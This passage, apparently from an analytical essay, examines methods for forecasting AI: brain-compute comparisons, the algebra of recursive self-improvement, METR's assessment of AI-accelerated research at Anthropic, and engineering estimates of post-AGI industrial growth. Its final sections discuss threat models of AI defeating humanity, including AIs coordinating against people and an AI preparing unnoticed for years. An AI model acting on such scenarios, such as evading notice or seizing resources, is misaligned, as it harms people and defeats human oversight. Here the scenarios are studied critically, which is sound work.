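If a task uses a thousandth of the brain's capacity and a hundred-thousandth of the machine's, the machine can do 100 times as much work of this kind as the brain, so R is 100.

| Task | Share of machine | Drexler's guess at share of brain | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in 10 images a second | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 100 |
| Transcribing speech as it is spoken | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
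| Translating a sentence a second | 1/10,000 | 1/100 | 100 |

Drexler checked this against a later calculation by Moravec, who compared the retina with robot vision and scaled up by volume. It gives an R of about 10, but Drexler thinks the figure should be above 100 because an active retina works harder than average brain tissue. He concludes that a petaflop machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity, by a factor of ten or more.

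The share of the machine is a measurement, but the share of the brain is a guess, and Drexler invites readers to substitute their own. The visual cortex makes up more than a tenth of the brain, and he assumes that recognising objects as the machine does would take 1 percent of the visual cortex. The machine would only equal the brain if the task took just 0.01 percent. This design margin of 100 would absorb a large error in any one guess.

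The margin doesn't protect against a poor choice of tasks. Suppose mental arithmetic occupies 1 percent of someone's brain and produces one sum a second. The machine needs only one operation per sum, so R is ten trillion, which is clearly not a sensible estimate of how many brains the machine is equivalent to. Drexler's tasks are much better choices, because neural networks extract features from images in ways that resemble the early stages of human vision. But computers could already do all of them well by 2018. He had no ratio for planning a research project or understanding a joke, because no machine could do those well enough to be timed. If such tasks use relatively little of the brain's capacity but require a lot of computation from a machine, his three ratios are all too high, however closely they agree.

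Other ways of estimating the brain's computing power gave Drexler less support. He lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil's figure, which implies an R of 0.1, and three from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which imply values from 1 down to one ten-millionth, depending on how closely a computer has to imitate the brain's cells. The lowest values are for copying a brain in detail, which may not be necessary for a machine to do a brain's work.

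Later language models fit Drexler's conclusion fairly well. A network performs about two operations per parameter for each word or part of a word it produces. Even a network using a trillion parameters at once would need about 10¹³ operations per second to produce five of these a second, which is faster than most people talk. That is 1 percent of the computing power of Drexler's machine, and language models can do a much wider range of tasks than the three he considered.

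He accepts that training takes far more computation than running the finished system, but replies that developers need to train a system only once and can then run any number of copies. On a petaflop machine, training would take hours for his image and speech tasks and weeks for translation, while children need months or years to learn comparable skills. He concedes that the networks of the time needed enormous amounts of data and generalised poorly.

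The argument shows at most that affordable hardware would be fast enough "given suitable software". Drexler doesn't estimate when anyone will have that software, and his comparison provides no way to estimate it. A forecaster could still use his figure in a model that produces dates. If the brain performs at most 10¹⁴ operations per second, the network in Cotra's calculation could be 100 times smaller than she assumed. It would then need roughly 100 times fewer training examples, making the training run about 10,000 times cheaper. At her growth rates, the medium-horizon run would become affordable in about 2034, ten years earlier.

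## How does each method treat the speed of AI takeoff?

Cotra's 2020 forecast stopped at the first transformative AI and assumed that, until then, people would do the research and algorithms would improve at a steady rate. If AI systems take over the research, each improvement in AI can speed up the next one. AI takeoff could then last months or decades, depending on how strong this effect is.

### AI that does AI research

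In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler pointed out that the tasks AI can automate include the tasks that make up AI research. The argument has three steps:

1. AI can do every task that people do.
2. AI research consists of tasks that people do.
3. So AI can do AI research.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is an existence claim about future systems, and someone who doubts it can point to work that is hard to divide into tasks, as Ngo did. The conclusion implies a feedback loop in which AI research produces better AI, which then does more research. Drexler argued that people could guide and monitor this loop from outside without slowing it down.

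The argument doesn't show how fast the loop would run. Engineers have used computers to design better computers since at least the 1970s, and that loop coincided with decades of steady growth.

The speed also depends heavily on whether AI does every part of the research. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the other 10 percent at their usual pace, research goes ten times as fast. A more capable AI would speed it up further only by taking over some of the work people still do.

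### How long each doubling takes

In the standard growth model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software quality means how much useful work AI can do on that hardware, so doubling it doubles the research done on the same chips. The model's main quantity is r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort since the field began doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done would make the software four times as good.

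The time each doubling takes follows in four steps:

1. One doubling of effort gives r doublings of quality, so one doubling of quality takes 1/r doublings of effort. Total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling of quality needs the same factor again, but starts from a larger total. The extra effort it needs is therefore 2^(1/r) times the extra effort the last one needed.
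3. The AI doing the research is now twice as good, so it supplies effort twice as fast.
4. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives

time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 2, total effort has to rise from 1 to 1.41 for the first doubling of quality and from 1.41 to 2 for the second. The second doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the first (an increase of 0.59 rather than 0.41), but at twice the speed it takes 0.71 times as long.

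When this factor is below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, which is the first doubling time divided by (1 − factor). For r = 2, the total is about 3.4 times the first doubling time. For r = 0.7, the factor is about 1.35, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research and keeps getting better at it.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

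| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32 times better) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) | All further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months | Over within 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months | Over within 55 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 5 years | Never over |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | 27 years | Never over |

Software cannot become infinitely good in 20.5 months, so for r above 1 the model has to fail at some point. Either r falls below 1 as easier discoveries run out, or software quality reaches the best the hardware allows.

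Nobody has calculated that limit, but the brain gives a rough idea of how much room there is below it. On one of Cotra's estimates, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32. If developers need 10²⁷ operations to train a leading AI model, then the brain learns with about a thousandth of the computation, which leaves room for efficiency to double about ten times. This is the kind of lower bound that exploratory engineers look for, though a loose one. The estimate of the brain's operations could be wrong by a factor of 100, and a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

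Design arguments and algebra can therefore settle some parts of the question, and others need data or a forecast:

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| If r stays above 1 and nothing else limits research, doublings get shorter | Conditional analysis | The algebra above |
| Software could become a thousand times better on the same hardware | Existence claim | A workable method, or a system that already learns that cheaply |
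| r is above 1 now | Measurement | Records of research effort and of the resulting progress |
| r will stay above 1 for ten doublings | Forecast | Evidence on how returns have changed in similar fields |
| Shortages of chips won't slow the research | Measurement now, forecast later | Evidence from companies whose AI already does much of the work |

### Estimates of r

If research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio of their growth rates. The comparison of Cotra's forecast with later data found that algorithms had improved by about 200 percent a year, so quality roughly tripled each year. The hard part is deciding what to count as effort.

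If the number of researchers grew by 50 percent a year over the same period, counting only researchers gives an r of log 3 / log 1.5, or about 2.7. But researchers also had much more computing power for their experiments. If total effort grew as fast as computing power, which at least quadrupled each year, r is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.8. The same history therefore fits both an accelerating takeoff and a slowing one.

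Published estimates are correspondingly wide. In 2025 Tom Davidson, whose earlier model extended Cotra's, and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, there is a nearly 60 percent chance that r is above 1. They also guessed that, once AI had fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress at recent rates in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

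The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 is closer to the fast end, with superintelligence arriving roughly a year after AI that can replace the best programmers. In July 2026 Epoch AI judged it "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all of AI research. Epoch AI had done its own empirical work on the question and did not find the bottlenecks clearly strong enough to prevent this.

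### Bottlenecks

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. In the model above, doubling AI labour doubles the amount of research, even if the number of chips stays the same. Critics object that a large staff of brilliant researchers would spend most of its time waiting for results. If those researchers are AI systems, they also need chips to run.

One way to include this is to let the rate of research grow with labour raised to a power a, where a lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the labour then multiplies the rate of research by 2^a instead of 2, and the factor between one doubling time and the next becomes

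2^(1/r − a)

Doublings get shorter only if r × a is greater than 1. With r = 2 and a = 0.5, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is steadily exponential and the takeoff doesn't finish in 20.5 months. With r = 1.2, a would have to be above 0.83 for doublings to get shorter.

A stronger version of the objection is that experiments limit the speed-up. If they take up half of research time and AI can't shorten them, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of research.

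People who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that better software reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given result. This argument works well for experiments on small models, but less well if researchers can only recognize the most valuable discoveries in very large training runs, which need as many chips as a company can get. More hardware would also relieve the shortage, but somebody has to manufacture the chips and power them.

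### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best evidence so far of what happens when AI does a large share of it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined staff surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on training compute, headcount and code. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

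The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores are too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer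 to 1.3 or 3.

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, since returns to research diminish and progress has relied on ever more computing power. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of the project's staff came to accept the doubling, but they still disagreed among themselves.

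Staff at Anthropic reported much larger gains. Those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's 2025 trial with programmers had shown that such self-reports can be far off.

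Even if the staff reports were right, they could be consistent with a doubling of overall speed. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other 45 percent, the whole job goes about twice as fast. That 45 percent might be spent waiting for experiments or choosing which ones to run.

The amount of code produced is another indirect measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR put this figure into several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as it used to be, which is doubtful when AI writes it. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

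METR learned that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But METR was not confident about this, because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information.

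### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which anyone estimating r for Anthropic would need.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster and increase the risks that worry METR. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

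The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. This is possible, since METR based its conclusions partly on the redacted evidence. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

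METR disclosed some pressures on its independence. During the period, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

### A jump or a steeper slope

If scores rise faster for a year, research may have sped up, or there may have been one unusually large advance. Only a speedup in research would suggest a feedback loop, because a single advance need not lead to another.

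Anthropic's public models fit the second story fairly well. As thezvi notes, one can draw a jump at the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of models, and leave the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, though he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a middle position fits quite well, in which scores jump at Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, research has still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

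Epoch AI points out, in its own tests for acceleration, that a company can also appear to be progressing faster just because it releases models more often. One of Epoch's remedies is to interpolate between record-setting models.

Like METR's time horizons, the index covers only tidy, checkable tasks, so it could make the loop look stronger than it is. But METR also says the index may sometimes have risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

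### From a doubling to a takeoff

A doubling in speed is not an estimate of r, because r describes what happens on fixed hardware and Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout. The doubling also shows only how fast research is going at one moment, while a takeoff depends on whether the pace keeps rising.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

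A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the word "if". Suppose Anthropic now works at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after what would have been two years' worth of progress at the old pace. That doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, the one after it takes three, and the whole series takes two years. Now suppose that each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last. The next one still takes a year, but the one after it needs four years' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic would then be working at four times that pace, so this doubling also takes a year. The pace keeps doubling once a year for as long as the pattern lasts. The past year's scores are compatible with both assumptions, and also with a constant pace.

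*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separated two conclusions that readers had drawn from METR's work. Davidson thought the work strongly supported shorter timelines to full automation of AI research, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He only moderately changed his estimate of how likely an accelerating takeoff would be after that, since such a takeoff depends on three links in the feedback loop.

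The first link is from better AI to more research labour. Davidson found much stronger evidence for it than he had expected, because a moderate rise in the index had brought a large increase in useful labour. The second link is from labour to total research effort, where experiments might become a bottleneck. He argued that a doubled pace of progress already rules out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. He still thought compute shortages might begin to slow progress somewhat later, which he had always considered the most plausible form of the objection. The third link is from research effort to better AI. He raised his estimate of this link a little because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example in reinforcement learning.

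Davidson's argument against the economists depends on METR's central estimate of a twofold acceleration. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase, it has made research about 1.8 times as fast, so the work that AI can't speed up is at most 56 percent of the original total. If the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, AI has made research about 1.24 times as fast, and that share could be as large as 81 percent, so a strong bottleneck would still be possible.

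### The fastest case and the steady past

A calculation with r = 2 and no bottlenecks shows how short a takeoff could be under those assumptions, but people often repeat its result as though it were the most likely outcome. Suppose someone gives a 40 percent chance that r is far enough above 1 for a fast takeoff, a 50 percent chance that in that case chips don't hold research back, and a 70 percent chance that, given both, software still has a long way to improve. Their probability of the fast takeoff is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14 percent, which is high enough to worry about, but they should expect something slower.

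Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they argue that AI has always improved steadily and so cannot take off quickly. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected, before the METR report, that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Both forecasts were reasonable given the trend but probably too low.

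Steady past progress is also much weaker evidence of steady future progress than it seems. While people do the research, better software doesn't produce more researchers, so there is no feedback loop. Suppose total research effort doubles every two years because companies keep hiring. With r = 2, software quality doubles every year, and with r = 0.7 it doubles about every 2.9 years. Both are straight lines on a logarithmic chart for as long as people do the research. Once AI does it, each doubling takes less time than the last if r = 2, and more time if r = 0.7.

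## What could advanced AI build, and how soon?

Even a fast software takeoff happens inside computers, so to change the physical world, AI systems would also have to design machines, test them and get them built. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra imagines a vast population of superhuman AI agents and thinks that within a year or two they will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

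The year or two begins once those agents exist, so the forecast has no calendar date. It also depends on claims that the technologies are possible, and the claim about molecular manufacturing is still disputed. Cotra gave a looser version in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. She saw a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. That version could still be true if AI arrives late or the factories take a decade.

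### Epoch AI's proposal

JS Denain and Anson Ho wrote the essay that quotes Cotra, and a crosspost notes that their views are not necessarily those of Epoch AI as a whole. Even if AI improves as quickly as they think plausible, Cotra's claim also requires that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back, which they think almost nobody has checked. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, so development time must depend on the technology as well as the workers.

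They propose that some researchers check it in three steps:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI. For example, each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, a chip made by Nvidia. The assumptions might also cover how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

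The researchers would then vary the assumptions and see how the answer changes.

The definition of "near-light-speed spacecraft" matters a great deal, because the term covers craft with very different energy needs. Launching a one-kilogram probe at 99 percent of the speed of light, with a launcher that wastes half its energy, takes about 10¹⁸ joules, which the world uses in roughly 17 hours. Launching a 1,000-tonne ship the same way would take the world's entire energy supply for more than 1,900 years.

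A simple model shows what the other two steps involve:

time = design work / (number of AIs × speed) + rounds of testing × length of each round

Suppose a technology needs ten million expert-years of design work and eight six-month rounds of testing. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that any number of AIs can share the work is generous.

| AI workforce | Rounds of testing | Design | Testing | Total |
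|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million at human speed | 8 | 10 years | 4 years | 14 years |
| 10 million at human speed | 8 | 1 year | 4 years | 5 years |
| 10 million at 10 times human speed | 8 | 5 weeks | 4 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 billion at 100 times human speed | 8 | Under an hour | 4 years | 4 years |
| 10 million at 10 times human speed | 2 | 5 weeks | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Beyond a certain point, extra workers make almost no difference unless they also find ways to run fewer or shorter tests. Someone who agrees with Cotra and someone who expects decades may therefore agree about how good the AI will be but disagree about how much the testing can be reduced.

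Denain and Ho answer three objections. One is that people have already done this work, but they reply that most of it is about different questions. Economists estimate the effect of AI on GDP, which is little help in predicting when a particular machine will exist. Other writers point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence about factories. Exploratory engineers have designed specific technologies, but usually without stating how much AI labour is available. They know of only one public analysis that includes this information, Damon Binder's work on energy.

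Another objection to the proposal is that the future is too uncertain and that exploratory engineering never works. The proposal's defenders cite Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's satellites as counterexamples, and add that finding a plausible engineering path is easier than predicting when a technology will exist. This is true, but it only partly defends the proposal, because the third step requires estimating a duration, which engineers got wrong for the space shuttle.

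The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho reply that researchers can start by modeling AIs that match human experts and treat the result as a lower bound on what smarter AIs could do.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that travel between galaxies is fairly easy. If so, civilisations in millions of galaxies have had time to reach us, which makes it stranger that we see none. To support the claim, they worked out how humanity could make the journey. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so the first assumption implies that people will eventually be able to build self-copying machines and AI.

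The energy would come from a swarm of mirrors and collectors around the Sun, built from material mined from the planet Mercury. The project would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels would turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, and a tenth of that power would go into launching material into space, which would take nine megajoules per kilogram. Half the material would be usable for collectors, and turning each load into working collectors in orbit would take five years.

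On these figures, a collector gathers enough energy to replace itself in about three days, so the five-year delay takes up nearly all of each cycle. The collectors still multiply so quickly that Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four. Errors in the starting conditions hardly matter. If the first array were a hundred times smaller, the project would need about one extra cycle. Half of Mercury's mass would make collectors half a millimetre thick, though a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over struts, would probably be enough.

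Electromagnetic guns would then fire self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach. Most of the probe designs include a rocket for slowing down on arrival.

| How the probe slows down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the energy, 30-gram replicator | The same, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
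| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket (the expansion of the universe slows it) | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The replicator is the part of the probe that has to copy itself on arrival. According to Epoch AI, Armstrong and Sandberg took a probe design from the 1980s. Robert Freitas published that design, which had a 500-ton replicator, in 1980, and they used it only as an upper limit. Their headline figure of six hours depends on a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and arms, and nobody has designed one. They thought this weight reasonable because an acorn can weigh one gram and still build a large structure that makes more acorns. The difference between six hours and 11,400 years is trivial for the puzzle about aliens, since galaxies are billions of years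 old, but it is decisive for a claim about what AI could do in a year or two.

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the design. They assume the fission rocket gets 90 percent of the theoretical energy out of its fuel, though the reactor designs they cite could reach just over 50 percent. At 50 percent, their formula gives a probe of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 35, and the 30 minutes become about two days, but these increases are far too small to change their conclusion.

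Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send probes to other galaxies might fail if space contains more dust than they assume. A grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe traveling at 99 percent of light speed, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy in the hope that one gets through. The number required grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. If that density were ten times higher, each galaxy would need nearly 10¹⁵ unshielded probes at that speed. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that travel beyond the nearest galaxies would then be difficult.

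They also say that humanity could start the project within decades of AI and self-copying machines becoming available, which they expect at some point in "the next few millennia". Superhuman AI would supply the first of those technologies, but it would still have to develop the self-copying machines.

### A power grid that copies itself

Binder works at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, he asks how quickly an economy could expand its energy supply if robots did all the work. His main quantity is the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Energy then limits growth to

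growth rate ≤ 1 / payback time

so with steady exponential growth the panels can't double in less than 0.69 × 10, or about seven days.

Today's solar farms take more than a year to generate the energy used to build them, largely because manufacturers build panels to survive 25 years outdoors. Such durability is unnecessary in an economy that doubles every few weeks, so Binder designs every part to last one year. His panel is a plastic film with two very thin light-absorbing layers. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. Building enough of this system to supply one watt steadily takes about 0.9 megajoules, which it delivers in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

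Factories take energy to build too. Manufacturers normally spread that energy over decades of output, but in an economy that doubles every two weeks most factories are only weeks old and have produced little. The payback time therefore rises with the growth rate g. For this design, Binder's figures give

10.4g + 154g² = 1

where g is the growth per day and the squared term is the cost of the factories. The solution is about 0.054, which means a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories makes it 16. Binder's four versions of the grid, with and without batteries and long lines, range from 9 to 23 days.

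Claude, an AI model, helped with the design and estimated each factory's weight and construction time. To check the result without relying on those estimates, Binder gave the grid as much factory equipment as American industry had in 2017. The grid doubled in 32 days, so a doubling time of weeks looks fairly secure.

Some parts of the design are less certain to work. One battery catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. A simpler catalyst would reduce the battery's efficiency only from about 55 percent to 50. The light-absorbing layers contain caesium, and known reserves would run out before the grid reached 100 terawatts. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and a grid that doubled every 16 days would grow from that level to 100 in under six weeks. Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible but doesn't supply one.

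Binder's doubling times show how fast growth could be if energy were the only constraint and everything else the grid requires, including robots and computer chips, took no resources to produce. Adding another sector to the calculation could only slow growth, so an economy that runs on this grid would take at least sixteen days to double. Showing that it could double within weeks would require a lower bound on its growth rate, which the calculation doesn't provide. Binder says that robots and chips may well be tighter constraints than energy, and that they are harder to reason about from first principles.

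Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, comes closer to giving a lower bound. He used US government records of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and replaced the human workers with robots and chips. The modeled economy doubles its output about once a year. It uses production methods that people have already run at full scale, so his main assumption is that AI can do the workers' jobs.

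That rate applies only once the robots exist. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double from today's level, with electricity supply doubling in about four years and again in another two. Two years after AGI, the AIs would therefore still be working with roughly the industry we have now. A first molecular machine or a one-kilogram probe might not need a bigger economy, so Cotra could still be right, but fast-growing factories can't be the reason to expect such things within two years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also expects industrial growth to take off later than AI software and to proceed more slowly. It suggests that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, but the last and fastest of its three stages already uses nanotechnology, so it would be circular to cite that speed as evidence that AI would develop nanotechnology quickly.

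### What the calculations leave out

Leaving a detail out of a design weakens a claim about what is possible if that detail could make the machine fail or slow it down. Other omissions affect only how likely someone is to build the machine.

| Left out | Armstrong and Sandberg | Binder's power grid | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains | How a 30-gram machine makes everything it needs from an asteroid | Chips, robots and a substitute for caesium | The bound |
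| Testing | Nobody can rehearse a flight that lasts billions of years | A year outdoors for new panels and batteries | The bound, until the tests succeed, and the forecast, because they take time |
| Politics | Who may dismantle a planet | Land, permits and trade | Only the forecast |
| Motive | They assume a shared "burning desire" to colonise the universe | He assumes that owners reinvest in growth | Only the forecast |

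Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a whole civilisation needn't agree to expand, because a single group that wants to spread, escape or get there before a rival would be enough. Binder similarly argues that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighbouring state, and that a country that abstains will fall behind one that doesn't. He expects regulation to slow the process and thinks that slow adoption might delay it by a few years. He also points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

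These arguments about competition are reasonable, but they are forecasts about governments and companies, and the production tables don't support them. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This comment is fair to the calculations but a little harsh on Binder's essay, which does discuss what could stop such an explosion.

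### A billion experts

Denain and Ho reason about superintelligence by first considering a billion AIs that are each at least as good as top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. If an analyst could show that these AIs would develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could do it too, and the analyst wouldn't have to guess what the smarter ones would think of.

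For the argument to work, the smarter AIs must be at least as good at everything the project requires. The best chess programs have been far stronger than any person for decades, but they can't run a laboratory. The smarter AIs must also have the same resources. If each uses a thousand times as much computing power, there may be only a million of them rather than a billion. The argument also sets only a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. If a billion ordinary experts would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, though Denain and Ho think even a negative result would help people see which abilities they disagree about.

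Karnofsky applied this reasoning to conflict between AI and people in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, because AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together. Cotra's figures show how there could be so many AIs. On her short-horizon estimate, training a brain-like AI takes 10³² operations and running it takes 10¹⁶ a second. The computing power used for one training run would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. This calculation doesn't show that the copies would have machines, money or anyone's permission to act.

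Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the argument further. *Contra EY* quotes him offering a "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone if it had no wish to avoid doing so. He means that a superintelligence would find a plan at least as good as any he can think of. His plan sets a lower bound only if it is known to work, and it relies on molecular manufacturing, for which nobody has a proven design. If the design has a 30 percent chance of working, it supports the conclusion with at most 30 percent confidence.

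Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that an AI needs only one route to work. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* warns readers against dwelling on the implausibility of one scenario when there are many others. If ten independent routes each had a 10 percent chance of working, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one works. But if all ten require the AI to prepare unnoticed for years, and the chance of that is only 20 percent, then the chance that any of them works can't exceed 20 percent.

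### Easy calls

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", they argue that an endpoint can be predictable when the path to it is not. For example, anyone can predict that a given lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, or that an ice cube will melt in hot water without following every molecule. They think it is similarly easy to predict that people will eventually do what physics allows, but hard to predict when. They call it a "very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity.

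The lottery and the ice cube are easy to predict because people can count the possibilities. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million combinations, and all but one lose. Physicists can similarly show that nearly every arrangement of the molecules leads to melted ice. Nobody has a comparable count of the ways AI might develop, so the claim that nearly all of them end the same way needs separate support. Both the prediction that people eventually do whatever is physically possible and Drexler's image of a finish line are too broad unless somebody has a reason to want the result. "Eventually" could also mean centuries from now, so the prediction doesn't support Cotra's figure of a year or two.

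Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence in conflict with us to use weapons we didn't know were possible, and they compare our position to that of the Aztecs facing guns. The comparison is a good reason not to feel safe just because we can't think of a way to lose. But it is evidence from a past case, of the sort forecasters use, and it doesn't establish a bound. The Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies and brought smallpox, so better weapons only partly explain their victory.

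A theory that predicts only where things will end up is hard to test before then, because almost anything that happens along the way is compatible with it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an easy call can be wrong. Their example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a fall of about ten kilometres when her plane broke up in 1972.

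### Experiments, motive and opportunity

*Contra EY* asks whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. If it had to run many experiments, it would need laboratories and time, and people would have more chances to notice. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the closely related objection that even a superintelligence would take a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage.

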